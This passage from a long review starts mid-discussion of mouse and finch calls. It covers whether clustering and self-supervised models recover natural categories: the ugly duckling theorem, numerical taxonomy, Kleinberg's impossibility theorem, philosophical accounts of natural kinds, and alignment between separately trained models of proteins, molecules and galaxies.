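- They looked for gaps between types. Even very different mouse calls had a fairly smooth series of real calls connecting them, while the finch syllables did not.

This kind of autoencoder pushes its embeddings towards one smooth cloud, which could hide weak clusters, but it did not hide the finch's clusters. MUPET's acoustic measurements also produced worse clusters of mouse calls than the autoencoder. Goffinet and colleagues add that other mouse strains might have distinct call types, and that a few rare calls in a very large sample could fill real gaps between clusters.

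### A cluster or a region of a continuum

A category is a cluster if its members are concentrated in one area, with few items between that area and the next. It is a region of a continuum if items are about as common at its boundary as on either side, so someone has to choose where to put the boundary.

Suppose two call types are equally common and differ only in pitch. Each type's pitch follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the averages are a distance $d$ apart. The combined distribution is

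$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} N(x;\, 0, \sigma^2) + \tfrac{1}{2} N(x;\, d, \sigma^2)$$

where $N$ is the bell curve. It has two peaks only if $d$ is greater than $2\sigma$. At exactly $2\sigma$ there is no dip between the types, yet a classifier that draws the line halfway is right 84% of the time. At $4\sigma$, calls at the midpoint are about a quarter as common as at the peaks, and the classifier is right 98% of the time. A probe can therefore identify call types quite accurately even when they do not form clusters.

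A good silhouette score does not prove that calls form clusters. If calls are spread evenly along a line and a clustering program splits the line in the middle, the average silhouette score is about 0.63, even though there is no gap anywhere. This is why Goffinet and colleagues' comparison with a single random cloud matters.

Torrisi, Nolasco and colleagues (2026), in *Embryonic Exposure to VPA Influences Chick Vocalisations*, measured 20 acoustic features of 5,924 chick calls and tried different numbers of clusters. Two clusters gave the best silhouette score, 0.262, but a UMAP plot showed a continuum. The silhouette score cannot be calculated for a single cluster, so the comparison could not have shown that one cluster fit better than two. The researchers again found two clusters in a second set of chicks, as one would expect if they had divided a similar continuum. The two groups may still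 be useful for comparing chicks, much as "tall" and "short" are for comparing people.

### What a failed recovery can show

A method that finds whatever types people propose provides no evidence for them. The value of a match depends on how often the method would find one anyway:

$$\frac{P(\text{discrete} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{continuous} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{discrete})}{P(\text{continuous})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{discrete})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{continuous})}$$

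If a method reports a match 95% of the time for both discrete and continuous repertoires, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a match does not change the odds that a repertoire is discrete. If it reports a match for 90% of discrete repertoires and 20% of continuous ones, a match multiplies those odds by 4.5, and a failure to match divides them by 8.

Goffinet and colleagues' method found clusters in finches but not in mice. Its finding for finches is more convincing because the method doesn't find clusters in every species. The negative result for mice is also unlikely to be a general failure to detect clusters, since the method found them in finches. The same approach did find other structure in mice. In 118 recording sessions from 36 animals, nearly all the sessions from the same mouse had similar mixtures of calls, and the sessions separated by genetic background.

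*Improving the workflow to crack Small, Unbalanced, Noisy, but Genuine (SUNG) datasets* used a small collection of bonobo calls, so it gave UMAP the hand-assigned categories. The resulting map can help to check whether the labels are consistent, but it cannot show that the categories would appear without labels, because UMAP used them to draw the map.

A category can be real even if its members do not form a separate cluster. Different marmosets' calls overlap, for example, even though the marmosets are separate animals. Human consonants also blend into one another on Sainburg and colleagues' maps, but listeners hear them as distinct. The lack of clusters shows only that the measured features have no gap at the boundary, as with the neuron types that vary continuously within a family.

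Other evidence can help show which boundaries matter to the animals. In Bengalese finches, Sainburg and colleagues found that some syllables with the same human label formed several clusters, and that different syllables tended to come before and after each cluster. For 13 of 15 birds, the clusters predicted the sequence of human labels better than the labels themselves did. The clusters had therefore captured real differences that the people labelling the song had missed.

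The most direct test of whether mice hear their calls as distinct types would be to play them a series of calls that changes in equal steps. Swamp sparrows respond to gradual changes in syllable length as if there were a sharp boundary, and Goffinet and colleagues accept that mice might do something similar. If they do, the call types would exist in how mice hear the calls, and a model trained only on the sounds might never find them.

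## Whether any data set has one correct grouping

No program can sort data into groups until someone has chosen what counts as similar, and even then two sound methods may produce different groups. Natural categories may still exist, but a clustering program will find them only if its measure of similarity gives weight to the right properties. Anyone who claims that a model found such a category therefore has to explain where its measure came from.

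### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that counting the properties two things share doesn't measure how alike they are if every possible property counts equally. He called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

The problem arises even with three galaxies. One is blue with arms, one is red with arms, and one is red without arms. Each property defines a group of these galaxies, and there are eight possible groups, including the empty one.

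| Galaxies in the group | A property that picks them out |
|---|---|
| None | Blue without arms |
| First | Blue |
| Second | Red with arms |
| Third | No arms |
| First and second | Arms |
| Second and third | Red |
| First and third | Red or armed, but not both |
| All three | Red, armed or both |

Any two of these galaxies appear together in exactly two groups, so by this count every pair is equally alike. Logic alone gives no reason to exclude "red or armed, but not both", even though it sounds contrived. Someone who treated it as a basic property called "rarmed" could define "armed" as "red or rarmed, but not both". In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) compares the theorem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an artificial colour word that mixes green and blue.

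With $n$ distinguishable objects there are $2^n$ possible groups. A group that contains two particular objects can include or leave out each of the other $n-2$, so any two objects share $2^{n-2}$ groups. Any two galaxies out of ten share 256 of the 1,024 groups. Counting complete clusterings doesn't distinguish one pair from another either. There are 15 ways to sort four galaxies into clusters, and every pair is together in five of them.

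*Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (Blumson, 2022) considers several ways to answer no. One is to deny that contrived properties are real properties. But Blumson argues that the best-known theory of this kind, David Armstrong's, gives each object only one property, so that no two different objects resemble each other. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and give them different weights. If "arms" has a weight of 3, "red" has a weight of 1 and the rest have none, the first two galaxies are the most alike, but swapping the weights of "arms" and "red" makes the second and third the most alike.

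The theorem does not specify where the weights come from. Goodman thought they reflect what matters to people, while the philosopher David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others. The dispute over what models recover is partly the same disagreement. The claim that a model found natural categories requires weights based on objective naturalness, as in Lewis's view, and some evidence that the model learned them.

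In practice, researchers measure a limited set of properties and combine them into a distance, which gives each property a weight even if nobody chooses it deliberately. Suppose four animal calls have a pitch of 4 or 6 kHz and last 50 or 80 milliseconds, with one call for each combination. If the researcher records pitch in kilohertz and length in milliseconds, calls of the same length are 2 apart and calls of the same pitch are 30 apart, so a program set to find two clusters will group the calls by length. With pitch in hertz instead, calls of the same length are 2,000 apart, and the program will group them by pitch.

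### Numerical taxonomy

Biologists had already tried to classify organisms by computed similarity. In *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963), Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath objected that experts gave extra weight to whichever features they thought important. Sokal and Sneath proposed to score organisms on as many features as possible, weight them equally, compute the similarity of every pair and have a program build nested groups. Two biologists with the same data and settings would then get the same classification.

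Critics replied that the choice of characters and similarity formula decided the result. Even when every character counts equally, a biologist who records twenty characters for a wing and two for a jaw gives the wing ten times the weight. Numerical taxonomists could also choose between simple matching, which counts the characters on which two organisms agree, and the Jaccard index, which ignores characters that both lack. Suppose that, out of ten characters, organism A has only the first, B has only the second, and C has the first and four others that A and B lack. Simple matching puts A closer to B, because they agree on eight characters while A and C agree on six, but the Jaccard index puts A closer to C, because A and B have no characters in common.

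| Pair | Simple matching | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Simple matching groups A with B because both lack the same eight characters. The Jaccard index ignores shared absences and groups A with C, because A and B have no characters in common. Neither formula is wrong, but someone has to decide whether a shared absence counts as a similarity.

Sokal and Sneath hoped that similarities would stabilize as biologists added characters, so that the choice of characters would matter less. Training on more and more data rests on the same hope. But extra characters bring stability only if they come from the same kind of sample. A classification of insects based on larvae can stabilize around different groups from one based on adults.

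Blumson quotes James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who call classification by overall similarity "hopeless" because of the ugly duckling problem. If any characteristic counts, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally alike. This objection is too strong against numerical taxonomists, who never counted every possible characteristic. Their problem was that they had no independent way to tell a good selection of characteristics from a bad one.

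Most biologists eventually adopted descent as the standard for grouping organisms. Crocodiles look much more like lizards than like birds, but birds are their closer relatives. Biologists chose ancestry because it explains why organisms share so many features, including ones nobody has measured yet. They could not have arrived at that choice just by measuring overall similarity better.

### Kleinberg's theorem

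Suppose researchers have agreed on the distance between every pair of items. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proposed three requirements for any method that turns distances into clusters:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- **Richness:** for every way of dividing up the items, some set of distances makes the method produce it.
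- **Consistency:** if items in the same cluster move closer together and items in different clusters move further apart, the clusters stay the same.

No clustering method can meet richness, scale invariance and consistency together. Three items, A, B and C, are enough to show this. Richness requires that some set of distances makes the method put each item in its own cluster. Suppose these are 2 for AB, 3 for AC and 4 for BC. Richness also requires that another set makes it join A and B but leave C alone. Suppose these are 1, 5 and 5. Multiplying the second set by ten gives 10, 50 and 50, and scale invariance requires the method to still join A and B. But each of these distances is larger than its counterpart in the first set, where every item had its own cluster, so consistency requires the method to keep A and B apart. Other numbers lead to the same contradiction, because a large enough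 multiplier always makes every distance in the second set larger than its counterpart in the first.

A method can meet any two of the requirements. Single linkage, for example, starts with every item separate and repeatedly joins the two groups whose closest members are nearest. Which requirement it fails depends on when it stops joining groups.

| Stopping rule | Scale invariance | Richness | Consistency |
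|---|---|---|---|
| At a fixed number of clusters | Yes | No | Yes |
| When the next link is longer than a fixed length | No | Yes | Yes |
| When the next link is longer than a fixed share of the largest distance | Yes | Yes | No |

Researchers who set the number of clusters in advance, as Ofer and colleagues did with 917 protein families, therefore give up richness. Their program could not have divided the data into 600 groups.

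Most replies to Kleinberg reject consistency. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), give an example with six clusters that form three pairs. If the pairs move far apart, the six clusters are no worse than before, but three large clusters may now describe the data better. Consistency still requires the method to return the six. Ackerman and Ben-David therefore suggest applying the requirements to a score of how good a grouping is, rather than to a method that must return one grouping. Moving the pairs apart must then not lower the score of the six clusters, but the three may score higher. They prove that scores can meet all three requirements in this form, and they give several examples.

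*Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) keeps the focus on methods but requires consistency only when the best number of clusters stays the same. It defines the best number as the one whose last added cluster improves the fit by the largest proportion. Single linkage then meets all three requirements on any data. K-means, which groups items around cluster averages, meets them if the data have very clear clusters. The proof covers clusters of similar size in which every item is more than 5.3 times as far from any other cluster's centre as from its own. ESM-2's embeddings of protein families fall far short of this separation, since their average silhouette score was negative.

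Kleinberg's theorem doesn't make clustering impossible, but the replies to it don't show that clustering gives a unique result. Suppose 20 items lie in two parallel rows of ten, with neighbours in a row 1 apart and the rows 3 apart. With the number of clusters set to two, single linkage returns the two rows. K-means is designed to minimize the total squared distance between items and their cluster's average. That total is 165 for the two rows but only 85 if the left halves of both rows form one cluster and the right halves form the other. If each row were a lineage whose members gradually increased in size from left to right, single linkage would separate the lineages and k-means would separate small organisms from large ones.

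### Can clustering identify natural kinds?

In 2023, David Watson and Tom Sterkenburg, who both study the philosophy of machine learning, debated whether any data set has one correct grouping. In *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, Mollema (2024) describes their exchange and criticises both positions.

Watson claims that we learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms or something very much like them. People often group things around a typical example, much as k-means does, or split large groups into smaller ones, as Linnaeus did with species. Watson does not think it matters whether a brain or a computer carries out the procedure. He also does not think there has to be one correct grouping. If a set of photographs shows two breeds of cat and two breeds of dog, two clusters (cats and dogs) and four clusters (one per breed)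 are both correct, but they answer different questions. He rejects the stronger idea that natural kinds are whatever clustering would find under ideal conditions, because some kinds might be impossible to compute.

Sterkenburg's first objection is that a clustering algorithm needs a measure of distance, and may find natural kinds only with a good measure and well-chosen data. Scientists therefore do most of the work of finding natural kinds before the algorithm runs, and more afterwards, when they test whether the clusters support predictions. His second objection is that clustering has no agreed standard of success. Mathematicians can prove that a supervised learning method will probably make few errors on new cases, but clustering has no equivalent guarantee, and Kleinberg's theorem suggests that no ideal clustering method exists.

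Watson answered in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary* (2023). By Mollema's account, he agreed that many clustering algorithms produce useless categories, but thought it implausible that none could ever identify a natural kind. He also argued that the choice of distance is part of the algorithm. Supervised learning depends on similar choices, such as which errors to penalise, and if none of these counted as part of the algorithm, little of any algorithm would remain. On the second objection, he pointed to two standards that researchers can already test: whether clusters are stable when the data change slightly, and whether they generalise to new data. His restated claim was that clustering, or something very like it, is an essential part of any effort to identify natural kinds.

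Mollema thinks Sterkenburg asks too much. A method can help scientists approximate natural kinds even if no ideal version of it exists, and no property of an algorithm can settle whether a group is a natural kind, because that is a question about the world. But he also thinks the phrase "something very much like them" makes Watson's claim too easy to satisfy. Everyday categories often differ from scientific ones, as when people use "water" for liquids that contain much besides H2O. Mollema would therefore drop "natural" and say only that we identify kinds through clustering.

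Sterkenburg's first objection is the most relevant to trained models, but it doesn't make clustering results uninformative. For example, Goffinet and colleagues' choices made it possible to detect clusters but did not determine that finch vocalizations would form them and mouse vocalizations would not.

Watson's two standards are weaker than they look, because a grouping can meet both even when the data contain no boundary. If a program cuts an even spread of calls in half, the clusters will be stable, and a classifier trained on them will sort new calls accurately.

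Outside evidence helps more. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment, quotes Watson's example of checking whether patients in different disease subtypes survive for different lengths of time. The comment argues that this check is not part of clustering, so the algorithm only constructs clusters and someone else has to match them to kinds.

A difference in outcomes between two groups may not confirm the boundary between them. Suppose patients are spread evenly along one dimension of gene activity, and their yearly risk of death rises steadily from 10% at one end to 30% at the other. A program that cuts this range in half will produce two "subtypes" with average risks of 15% and 25%. The difference is real and may matter to doctors, but it shows that the dimension affects survival, not that there are two diseases. To support the boundary, researchers would need to find a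 sudden change in risk there, or few patients near it.

### What would count as a natural kind?

Whether a model has recovered a natural kind also depends on what a natural kind is, and philosophers disagree about that. The most influential account for biology is Richard Boyd's, defended in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991). For Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because causal mechanisms keep them together. Members need not share every property, so a species can be a kind in this sense even though its members vary. Common ancestry and interbreeding keep most of their features similar.

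On Boyd's account, a match between a model's clusters and human labels is only a first step, and researchers must also show that some mechanism holds each category's properties together. The broad neuron families in the Patch-seq study are good candidates because they differ in gene activity, shape and electrical behaviour, and genes that control a cell's development could explain these differences. A cluster that reflects which laboratory processed the cells would not qualify, because although it has a cause, that cause doesn't help predict how cells from another laboratory will behave.

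Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) object that many successful scientific classifications don't fit Boyd's account, and think philosophers should change the account instead of the science. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, drops the requirement for a mechanism and requires only that the properties form a stable cluster. On that view, the neuron families could already qualify because three kinds of measurement agree, even if nobody ever explains the agreement.

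John Dupré, in *The Disorder of Things* (1993), argues that there are many legitimate ways to divide the same things, each based on real similarities. Cooks and botanists group plants differently, and both can be right. Similarly, Hubble's classes and the division into fast and slow rotators could both be natural ways to sort galaxies. Brigandt's *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'* ties kinds to human aims and holds that one field can need different kinds for different purposes.

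If Dupré is right that there are many real ways to group things, recovering a natural category is easier but means less. A model that matches protein families has found one real set of similarities among many, and a model that groups proteins in some other useful way has not failed. This view fits the evidence from probes, which can often read several different classifications from the same embeddings, and it gives little support to the idea that every good learner would arrive at the same categories.

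*Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) comes closest to that idea. Franklin-Hall argues that natural kinds are the categories that best serve us and would also best serve a wide range of inquirers with other aims and abilities. The categories are "bottlenecks" because these different inquirers all end up needing them. Franklin-Hall calls the view anti-realist because it defines kinds by their usefulness to inquirers. But the world still affects which categories count as natural kinds, since it determines which ones are useful for so many purposes.

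On Franklin-Hall's account, one model's match with human labels would be weak evidence. A better test would use learners that differ in their senses, data and goals. Current models differ from people in some of these ways, but people chose their data and training tasks. The account also needs to limit which inquirers count, because an inquirer interested only in colour might have no use for the shapes of galaxies. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis raises a similar question, which he tries to answer with mathematical conditions in his later work on "natural latents".

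Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, concludes that the concept of a natural kind is obsolete because there are so many incompatible theories of it. Researchers don't have to accept that conclusion, but the claim that "the model discovered natural kinds" is too vague to test until they say which theory they mean.

### Do models that learn their own similarity escape the objection?

Numerical taxonomists chose their characters and formulas by hand, whereas a self-supervised model learns which patterns matter. A protein model might learn that swapping two similar amino acids rarely changes a protein much, while losing a particular glycine often does. Researchers are also unlikely to build in a category by accident, because they can't foresee how training a model to fill in hidden letters will weight millions of patterns.

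Training also provides a standard of success that clustering lacks, because researchers can check whether the model correctly predicts hidden amino acids in proteins that were not in its training data. This partly answers Sterkenburg's second objection, although this check tests the model's predictions and not any grouping that researchers later make from its embeddings.

His first objection still applies, because the training task and the data now determine what counts as similar. A model learns to record the differences that help with its task, as Geneformer did with batch effects. By that standard, two cells from the same laboratory are similar, but biologists wanted a different standard. The choice is more explicit in contrastive training, because the model learns to ignore whatever the alterations change.

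Prediction also leaves the distances between embeddings partly open. Suppose a model's last step multiplies an embedding $z$ by a table of weights $W$ to get its predictions. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$Wz = (WA^{-1})(Az)$$

The model could therefore use the embedding $Az$ with the weights $WA^{-1}$ and make the same predictions. For example, it could multiply one number in every embedding by 100 and divide the matching weights by 100. Its training loss would not change, but two proteins that were 1 apart on that number would be 100 apart, and a clustering program might group them differently, just as it might if a frequency were given in hertz instead of kilohertz.

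These scales aren't completely random in trained networks, because the starting weights and the training method favour some over others. But nothing in the task ensures that the favoured scales are the ones that matter to biologists. Whitening, which evens out the scales, made ESM-2's nearest neighbours a better guide to protein folds without changing what the model had learned.

Contrastive training constrains the distances between embeddings more than masked prediction does, because its loss depends directly on how similar two outputs are. But the loss may not be computed on the embeddings that researchers later cluster. Hayat and colleagues computed it on the output of a small second network instead. Contrastive training also requires researchers to decide which images count as the same. Masked prediction avoids that decision but gives them less reason to trust the distances.

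Researchers can measure how much these choices matter by rescaling the embeddings, using several clustering methods, and training new models on different data or with a different task. If a grouping appears under only one combination of choices, that combination probably produced it. A grouping that appears under many combinations is a better candidate for a natural category, unless the models all share the same bias.

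## Agreement between separately trained models

Researchers can compare two trained models by checking whether both place the same objects near each other, which requires no human labels such as protein families or cell types. In language, vision and several sciences, separately trained models agree more than expected by chance. But the agreement is often only broad, and models sometimes agree because they all miss the same information. Two sets of embeddings can also have matching neighbours but encode a physical property differently.

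### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers call this kind of agreement representation alignment. They can't measure it number by number, because one model may describe a protein with 480 numbers and another with 2,560, and the twelfth number in one has no link to the twelfth in the other. They compare the relations among objects instead. The most common measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Both models receive the same $n$ objects, and the researcher lists each object's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, then averages the share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

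$$O_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of object $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbours in model A. Suppose $k$ is 1 and each model places four proteins along a line. Model A puts P at 0, Q at 1, R at 4 and S at 6. Model B puts P at 0, Q at 10, S at 22 and R at 40.

| Protein | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | Q | Yes |
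| Q | P | P | Yes |
| R | S | S | Yes |
| S | R | Q | No |

The overlap is 0.75. Model B spreads the proteins much further apart, but this doesn't affect the overlap, which depends only on the order of the neighbours. Each protein has three possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would match a third of the time. In general, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$. Subtracting it from the score and rescaling so that a perfect match is still 1 gives (0.75 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.63.

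Neighbour overlap is a local measure. The best known global measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses the similarity of every pair of objects. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' embeddings, with each column shifted to average zero, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on the few directions along which the embeddings vary most.

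### The Platonic hypothesis and its revision

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene, and a good enough model of either will represent the scene.

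Huh and colleagues tested ordinary images and text rather than scientific data. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more a caption's nearest neighbours in that model matched the picture's nearest neighbours in the vision models. With ten neighbours per item, the highest overlap was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

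They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which a contrastive model learns which events happen close together. With enough data, the similarity of two events' embeddings approaches

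$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant, where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that events $a$ and $b$ occur together. If dogs and leads occur together 20 times as often as chance would produce, their similarity will be about 3.0 plus the constant, whether the model learned from pictures or from words.

The argument requires every kind of observation to record every event without loss, so that each picture has exactly one possible caption. Scientific instruments record only part of what they observe; a galaxy's spectrum, for example, doesn't show how many arms the galaxy has. Huh and colleagues accept this limit, and they also expect convergence only from models that do many tasks well, which matters more for science. They name protein structure prediction as a narrow task whose models might not converge with others. Most scientific models are narrow in this sense, so the hypothesis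 predicts less about them than about models that do many tasks.

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way similarity was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher scores even when their embeddings are unrelated. CKA rises by chance as embeddings get longer relative to the number of objects, and some models in the Wikipedia test had eight times as many numbers per embedding as there were objects. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 24 layers in one and 12 in the other, the reported score is the highest of 288, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

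To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and repeated the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best layers. They counted only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. The correction lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and their CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation with ability stayed at about 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout. They see this as a refinement, since models with the same layout would also have the same neighbours.

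Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) reply in *Back into Plato's Cave* that models agree only roughly even on which items are neighbours. Alexei Efros, who had earlier objected to the Wikipedia test, is a co-author. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, and in such a small set a picture's nearest neighbour may have little in common with it. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million items and still counted ten neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. The overlap between vision and language held steady only when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the larger set.

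Broad agreement of this kind may be enough for large categories, such as smooth galaxies and galaxies with arms, but protein families are much smaller. In the SCOPe test that Ofer and colleagues used, the average family held about 0.1% of the domains, so agreement about the nearest 1% would be weak evidence of agreement about families. However, Koepke and colleagues found much finer agreement between models that receive the same kind of input, as two protein sequence models do.

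### Molecules, materials and proteins

Edamadaka and colleagues ran the widest test in science, comparing 59 models of matter. Some models take molecules as strings of letters, others take the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others take protein sequences or structures. The researchers gave them up to 50,000 structures from each of several databases. They measured alignment mainly with a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of objects that are close neighbours in both models being compared.

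Models with different inputs agreed. For small molecules, some pairs of string and atom-position models agreed more closely than any pair of vision and language models in earlier work. The researchers point out that the small-molecule database makes agreement easier, because its molecules are small and close to their most stable shapes, so the string gives most of the relevant information. Protein sequence and structure models agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs for small molecules. However, two of the protein networks, ESM3 and ProstT5, appear twice in the comparison, once reading sequences and once reading structures, so some of that agreement may be between two uses of the same network.

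Edamadaka and colleagues also ranked models by how accurately they predicted the energy of materials, and found that the more accurate ones had embeddings more like those of the top model, Meta's UMA Medium. The Platonic hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the models in this part of the study were not self-supervised. They were interatomic potentials, which developers train to predict energies and forces taken from quantum-mechanical calculations. Models that accurately predict the same quantity must share information about it, so their convergence does not show that models without such targets would converge.

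Interatomic potentials make up 34 of the 59 entries. The list also includes a random baseline and counts each of three general language models once for each of three kinds of prompt. The self-supervised models include ChemBERTa, which reads molecules as strings, and ESM-2. Their results support the finding that different inputs lead to similar embeddings, but not the finding that better models are more alike.

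Models can also agree because their embeddings all lack the same information. Most of the potentials had been trained on inorganic materials. On similar materials, the weaker models differed from one another, as expected if each had different errors. Edamadaka and colleagues then tested the models on large organic molecules. They measured how much information two models share by checking whether a structure's nearest neighbour in one model also ranks near it in the other. On these unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models contained almost the same information, but they predicted energies badly. If every model recorded only the number of atoms in a molecule, they would all agree perfectly but contain very little information about chemistry. Researchers who find high agreement therefore need to check separately that the embeddings are informative.

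MACE-OFF was an exception to the convergence on small molecules. It predicted their energies well, but its embeddings were unlike those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, and they cite its weaker results on a more varied benchmark. Without such separate evidence, any accurate model whose embeddings differed from the rest could be dismissed as a poor solution, and the claim of convergence could not be tested.

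### Galaxies through different instruments

Astronomy offers a good test because several instruments observe the same galaxies and other measurements give their physical properties. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested eleven families of models on images from the ground-based Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), the James Webb Space Telescope and the Legacy Survey, and on spectra from the DESI instrument. Of the models that process images, only AstroPT had trained mainly on galaxies. The others had learned from everyday pictures, some of them with labels or captions, so the study is not purely about self-supervised learning, although none of those labels were galaxy classes.

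Larger models tended to contain more information about galaxies. The researchers fitted linear probes to predict a galaxy's redshift, its stellar mass, and its rate of star formation relative to that mass. The rank correlation between a model's size and its average accuracy was 0.51 for Webb images and 0.59 for HSC images.

When Borrell and colleagues compared models of adjacent sizes within a family, the pairs that predicted the properties better also had greater neighbour overlap, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.72. Overlap and accuracy were also correlated when they compared each model's embeddings of HSC images with embeddings of the same galaxies from another instrument, even after they accounted for model size. In nearly all of these tests, CKA showed no clear trend, which fits the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis.

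The match between images and spectra is the most impressive of these results. A spectrum is a single row of brightness values, and the spectrum model had never received an image. Any agreement with an image model must come from properties that affect both images and spectra, such as the ages of a galaxy's stars.

In the DINOv3 family, overlap rose with model size in only 9 of 27 comparisons, compared with 51 of 69 in the other families. Its smaller models were trained to imitate its largest one, and the larger of these resembled that model more and the models in other families less. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of the later tests of agreement. They explain why, but they made the decision after seeing that its results differed, so the correlations above describe the families that already fitted the hypothesis best.

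### Matching neighbours, failed predictions

In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this agreement is useful for science. Three of them had also worked on *The Platonic Universe*. The team compared HSC images with data from other instruments, using every layer of 36 models. All 139 comparisons showed more neighbour overlap than shuffled data, even after a correction for searching through the layers.

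But after the researchers allowed for embedding length, instrument and model family, model size had no reliable effect on the highest overlap, and overlap at the final layer was if anything lower in larger models. This is compatible with the link that Borrell and colleagues found between agreement and accuracy, which also held when they accounted for size, but it weakens the claim that making models larger makes their representations more similar. Part of the difference may come from DINOv3, which supplied six of the 36 models here.

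The researchers then tried to carry a prediction from one telescope to another. For each of 31 models, they fitted a linear probe that predicts redshift from the embeddings of one telescope's images, and applied it unchanged to the same model's embeddings of the other telescope's images of 45,000 sources. They scored the predictions with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

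where $y_i$ is the true redshift, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average redshift. A perfect predictor scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. Within one telescope's images, the mean score was 0.503. Between telescopes, every score was negative, and the median was −1.43, which means that the squared errors were 2.43 times as large as those from guessing the average. Yet in all 31 models, the two sets of embeddings had significantly overlapping neighbours.

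A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model gives each galaxy two numbers. Using images from the first telescope, the model places four galaxies with redshifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 at (1, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0) and (7, 0). A probe can then predict redshift perfectly by dividing the first number by ten. The second telescope's images change the embeddings but not the distances between them.

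| Embeddings from the second telescope | Neighbour overlap | Predicted redshifts | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 | 1 |
| Turned by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 4), (0, 7) | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2.33 |
| First number raised by 5 | 1 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 | −3.76 |

Neighbour overlap depends only on the relations among galaxies, but a probe depends on where they lie and in which direction redshift increases. The direction has changed in the second row. In the third row the direction is the same and the predictions still rank the galaxies correctly, but a constant error makes the score even worse. A negative $R^2$ can therefore result from either a change of direction or a constant shift, which might arise if one telescope's images are sharper or brighter. Researchers could distinguish the two by also measuring the correlation between predicted and true redshifts,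 which a constant shift doesn't change.

Duraphe and colleagues also limit their conclusion to linear probes applied to the second telescope without refitting. A probe refitted on some of that telescope's galaxies might work well, and the good scores within each telescope show that the models' representations contain redshift information. The results contradict the stronger claim that the models already encode redshift in the same form regardless of the instrument.

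Agreement was also a poor guide to which layers of a network hold the physical information. The researchers chose one layer by how well it matched the same galaxy across surveys and another by how well it predicted a physical property, and they did this for four properties in both directions of transfer. In all eight cases, the layer chosen by matching predicted the property worse, with $R^2$ lower by 0.06 to 3.62.

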